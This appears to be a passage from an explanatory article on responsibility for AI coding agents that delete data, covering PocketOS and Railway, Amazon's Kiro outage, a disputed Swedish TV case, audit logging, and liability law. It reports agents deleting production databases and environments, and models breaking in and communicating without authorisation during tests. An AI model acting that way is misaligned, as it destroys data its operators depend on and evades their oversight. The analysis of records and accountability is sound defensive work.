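| The company that runs the server | Who may set up such a job, and where the backups are | Reviewed the setup, and kept a backup out of the agent's reach |
| The maker of the agent's program | Permission prompts, the sandbox and the default settings | Blocked the command or held it for approval |
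| The model's developer | How the model tends to behave when a repair fails | Trained the model to stop and ask more often |
| The infrastructure provider | Which requests take effect at once, and what happens to the backups | Delayed the deletion |

In a company of six, one employee may have written the agent's instruction, issued its password and arranged the backups. If the agent runs on a schedule, that employee may also have made the last human decision months earlier, and the server may have changed since then. When someone starts a session by hand, it is at least clear who wanted the agent to run that day.

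The parties also differ in what they know and what they can change. Only the booking company knows which data it can't risk losing, but it can't retrain the model or change the hosting provider's interface. The model's developer can make destructive commands a little rarer for every customer without knowing anything about this server. The hosting provider doesn't know why a request arrived, but it can make every deletion reversible for two days.

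### The argument over PocketOS

The PocketOS deletion happened in a session that a person had started, and the companies involved disagreed publicly about who was at fault. Crane blamed Cursor for marketing safeguards that didn't work. He blamed Railway for accepting a deletion without confirmation, for storing backups in the volume they were meant to protect, and for issuing tokens with unlimited rights. He said he had contacted lawyers, and he left the model's responsibility for a later article. He listed no failures by PocketOS, although the company had left a powerful token within the agent's reach and had no recent backup outside Railway.

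Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, called the agent a "rogue customer AI" in a statement quoted by Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. He said it held a token with full permissions and had used an old part of Railway's interface that lacked the usual delay. His wording attributes the agent and the token to the customer, but he also concedes that the delay was missing.

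Abdelwahab conceded more on Railway's behalf. He wrote that Railway offered narrower tokens, but that its steps for creating one didn't make clear which to choose, and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required. The narrower tokens he lists are limited to a workspace, a project or an environment, which contradicts Crane's claim that nobody could limit a Railway token to one environment. Crane may still be right that nobody could limit one to a single kind of operation. A token for managing the live site's domains would have needed access to production, so it might still have been able to delete the production volume.

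ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, and Leib reports no reply from either. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* says neither company had made a public statement.

The Daily WTF, a website about programming mistakes, defended Cursor's documentation. According to the article, the documentation promises only that a person will approve each action when the agent uses an outside service's connector, and users give up this protection if they add the connector to an allowlist. The article suggests that PocketOS had turned such protections off. But Crane's post doesn't mention an allowlist, and the agent deleted the volume with a `curl` command in the shell, not through a connector. The passage on connectors therefore doesn't settle whether Cursor's program should have stopped that command.

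The AI Incident Database lists Crane as a deployer and Anthropic as the developer. These labels record each party's role and don't assign fault.

Most of the accusations can be true at the same time. PocketOS could have kept the token away from the agent, and Railway could have made the token's power obvious. Railway probably had the easiest fix, because one change to its interface protected every customer, and it made that change within days. Crane is right that a customer shouldn't have to lose data to discover such a gap. But a company that gives an agent access to its files also has to find out what the credentials in them can do, since nobody else can search those files.

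### Amazon and its Kiro agent

In mid-December 2025, customers of Amazon's cloud service, AWS, lost access to a tool that shows what they are spending. *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026), a Financial Times article of 20 February 2026, linked the outage to Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. Four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior employee described two recent outages in which engineers had let an agent resolve a problem "without intervention". That suggests the agent worked unattended, but the article gives no indication that it ran on a schedule.

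Employees also told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave the tools the same permissions as that person. They said that in both cases the engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval, which Amazon normally requires.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand, and that the disruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions. It had also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorization before every action by default, but the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

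The two accounts agree on more than Amazon's tone suggests. Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro was in use, and the safeguards it added afterwards include mandatory peer review for production access. Neither account specifies whether Kiro showed the engineer a prompt to approve the deletion. If it did, the engineer made the same mistake as most of Anthropic's paid testers. If someone had switched the prompts off, that decision matters more.

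Whether a second outage happened is also disputed. In its first statement to the Financial Times, Amazon referred to user error "in both instances", and in a statement quoted by Sherwood News it referred to "these brief events". Its public reply then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". These statements are consistent if there was a second incident but Amazon doesn't count it as affecting AWS. Amazon had earlier said that the second incident had no impact on a "customer facing AWS service". Someone who read only the public reply would probably conclude that there had been no second incident.

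In March 2026, after outages on its retail website, Amazon said that only one of them involved an AI tool. An engineer had followed wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon classed this, too, as user error that its systems had allowed to spread. The engineer did make the change, but the tool and whoever should have updated the wiki contributed too.

### The Swedish television season

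Both sides in the Amazon case accept that an agent was involved, but even that is in dispute in a Swedish case from October 2026. The channel TV4 postponed the new season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition, from 22 November to 2027 because the edited episodes had disappeared. The newspaper Aftonbladet cited unnamed sources who said that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server, and that the agent had deleted the finished season. The original footage survived, but the editors have to start again.

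The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* reports that TV4's answers changed. The channel first said it knew nothing about an AI agent. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, later said that the case didn't involve an agent acting independently, and that the main problem was a failed backup at Mastiff. TV4 then announced that its investigation had found human error at Mastiff, not AI. Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment. Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră* reports that TV4's own news department had initially repeated the newspaper's version.

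Lindqvist's earlier answer left room for AI to have played a part, since an agent that doesn't act independently can still delete files on someone's instruction, but the later answer left no such room. None of the reported statements explains what the person at Mastiff did wrong. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* notes that nobody has reported what the agent's job was. The published accounts also don't say whether a person or a timer started the agent, though the headline calls it unsupervised.

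The cause therefore remains disputed. TV4 could question its supplier directly, but it has a programme to promote and a business relationship to protect. Aftonbladet's sources may have seen the server's logs or only heard a rumour. Both versions imply that Mastiff had no working backup of the edited episodes.

### Are human error and agent error rival explanations?

"Human error" and "agent error" can be competing accounts of who issued a command. If an editor at Mastiff deleted the season by hand, the agent didn't do it. But when everyone accepts that an agent issued the command, the two labels usually describe different parts of the same accident. At Amazon, the engineer's broad permissions made it possible for Kiro to delete the environment, but Kiro's decision to do so needs a separate explanation.

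Both the model and its permissions affect how often an agent does damage. Suppose the booking company's agent attempts a destructive command on one night in 1,000, and its permissions let every attempt succeed. A model that makes half as many attempts would reduce damage to one night in 2,000. Narrower permissions that stop 95 per cent of attempts would reduce it to one in 20,000, and both changes together to one in 40,000. An investigator who settles on "agent error" or "human error" alone may replace only the model or fix only the permissions.

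Calling every accident user error also doesn't help an operator judge how well the agent works, because a person always gave the agent its access and so the label fits any damage an agent could ever do. Amazon is right that the same thing could happen by hand, but an operator also needs to know how often it happens each way. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but the article gives no figures. A fair comparison would count damaging changes per 1,000 changes of similar difficulty, made by people and by agents with the same permissions.

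Calling the damage agent error can excuse the people who set the agent up. A model can't pay compensation or be fired. If nobody accepts responsibility for the setup, the same scheduled task may run again the next night.

### Why the evidence is often missing

Outsiders can't settle the Swedish dispute from press statements, and insiders may have trouble too. If the agent shares an account with other users or programs, the server's records may not show which of them acted. The booking company's original agent uses the website's database password, so PostgreSQL can't distinguish a deletion by the agent from one by the website's code or by an employee using the same password. Similarly, Abdelwahab says Railway's interface treated the agent's request just like one from an automated build system because the token was valid.

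The server may also have recorded very little. By default, PostgreSQL doesn't log ordinary commands such as `DELETE`, and Linux doesn't keep a list of the files each account has removed. Both records exist only if an administrator turned them on before the accident. The booking company's agent could also delete the logs of its own earlier runs, because it is instructed to free disk space.

The model's own explanation is too unreliable to fill these gaps, and people can revise their written accounts. According to Fortune, internal Amazon documents about the retail outages originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but somebody removed that reference before the meeting. The edit may have corrected a mistake, since Amazon says only one outage involved an AI tool. An outsider can't tell without the earlier drafts and the evidence behind them.

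Responsibility can also depend on who noticed a problem and when. Most people would judge a company more harshly for ignoring a warning than for missing one, even if the damage was the same. US congressman Greg Casar wrote to Anthropic about its models' break-ins during security tests. In a follow-up letter, his office asked about the network logs and whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular, a security company, saw unusual activity in the test environments before 23 July. The letter also said that, by OpenAI's own account, an OpenAI team noticed unauthorized communication between models in late May but didn't escalate it.

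### Records that could settle a dispute

The most useful step is to give the agent its own account on every system it uses, as the rebuilt booking job does with `night_agent`. Any deletion by that account then came from the agent or from something the agent started. The company also needs to record who owns the schedule and which version of the instruction was in force. For the removal of an old export folder, the combined records might look like this:

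```text
02:00:01  scheduler   run=412  owner="Priya Shah"  instruction=v7
02:04:36  agent       run=412  request=remove_export  name=export_old
02:04:37  checker     run=412  result=passed  rules=v3
02:04:38  filesystem  account=export_remover  deleted=export_old
```

Priya Shah is the employee responsible for the job, and the checker is the company's fixed program. If customer documents disappeared along with the folder, these lines would show that the agent made a permitted request and that the checker wrongly approved it. The company would then look for a bug in version 3 of the rules. If the website's account appeared in the last line instead, the company would start by investigating the website's code.

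The agent must not be able to change these records. The server can send each log line to another machine as soon as it is written, using a credential that can add lines but not edit or delete them. On most Linux systems, any program can write to the system log, so a mistaken or manipulated agent could still add a false entry. The standard log service also records which account sent each message, and investigators should rely on that rather than on the message's wording.

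A supplier might still suspect the company of editing its own logs. The company can reduce this doubt by calculating a *hash* of each day's log, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file, and sending it to someone outside the company. Anybody with the log can later recalculate the hash and compare it with the one sent. A match shows that nobody has changed the file since then, but not that the original entries were true or complete.

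The company should also keep the full transcript, the settings, and the versions of the model and the agent's program. The transcript may contain customers' names and messages, so the company has to limit who can read it and how long it is kept.

Naming an owner for a scheduled job is useful only if that person has the authority to stop it. If the owner leaves, the scheduler should not start the job until someone else accepts ownership. The owner receives the alerts and has to answer questions about the setup. Ownership doesn't make that person solely to blame for an accident, since they may have had no control over the access token or the provider's interface.

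Even complete records can show only what someone did, not whether they should have acted differently. If an employee issued an account-wide token on 3 March, whether she was careless depends on what the provider told her and what a sensible person would have checked.

### What the law says

In California civil cases, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed someone may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule, *Civil Code section 1714.46* (Assembly Bill 316), has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers a small business that uses an agent as well as the company that built the model.

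The section doesn't make anyone automatically liable. Defendants can still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it, and how much other parties were at fault. According to a California Legislature analysis of the bill, a person suing for negligence still has to prove that the defendant breached a duty of care owed to them and that the breach caused their loss. Mondaq, a legal commentary site, calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

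If a car-rental firm sued PocketOS under California law, PocketOS couldn't defend itself by saying that Cursor's agent had acted on its own. It could still argue that Railway's unclear tokens had contributed to the loss. That rule wouldn't obviously stop Railway from calling the agent "rogue", because Railway hadn't developed, modified or used it. Each defendant could also argue that it hadn't foreseen such a deletion, though this becomes harder as more accidents are reported.

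The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), which revises its liability rules for defective products, counts software as a product and a developer of AI systems as a manufacturer. Member states must write these rules into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. National law then binds the manufacturers, along with certain importers and sellers.

The new rules cover products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The older product liability rules still apply to products that were on the market before then. In May, the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date from the 9 December given in the original text.

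Under the directive, an injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Once the injured person has made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, including records. If the manufacturer doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective.

However, the directive gives the booking company very little protection. It covers damage to natural persons, as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains, and a company isn't one. It also excludes the loss of data used for professional purposes, so the company couldn't claim for its deleted bookings. Someone who lost family photographs because a defective agent deleted them from a home computer would have a better case.

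Between businesses, the contract often decides who pays. Software and cloud suppliers commonly exclude liability for lost data and lost profits, and limit any other claim to the fees the customer paid over a set period, often a year. If the booking company pays £50 a month for its agent and loses £40,000 in bookings, a limit of one year's fees would let it recover at most £600. Some courts refuse to enforce unreasonable limits, but a small company would have to pay for the lawsuit first. The company may also owe full compensation to cottage owners and guests, who never agreed to the supplier's terms. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer can't use contract terms to avoid its liability to an injured person.

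### Who has to be told

On 9 October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed the false murder tip and other cases, the US government said it was now requiring AI companies to address security incidents involving their models and notify affected parties. The Business Times reports the demand alongside a White House statement from the Super Intelligence Force, a new government unit that oversees AI development and safety. The report mentions no statute, deadline or penalty, so it is unclear how the government would enforce the requirement. As reported, it applies to AI companies and not to businesses that use their agents, so it wouldn't oblige the booking company to tell anyone if its agent sent a false message to a stranger.

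Under EU and UK data protection law, the accidental destruction of personal data can count as a breach. The company that decides how the data is used then has to notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people affected. These duties apply whether a person, a script or an agent deleted the data, so a booking company whose agent destroyed guests' records would have three days to find out which ones.
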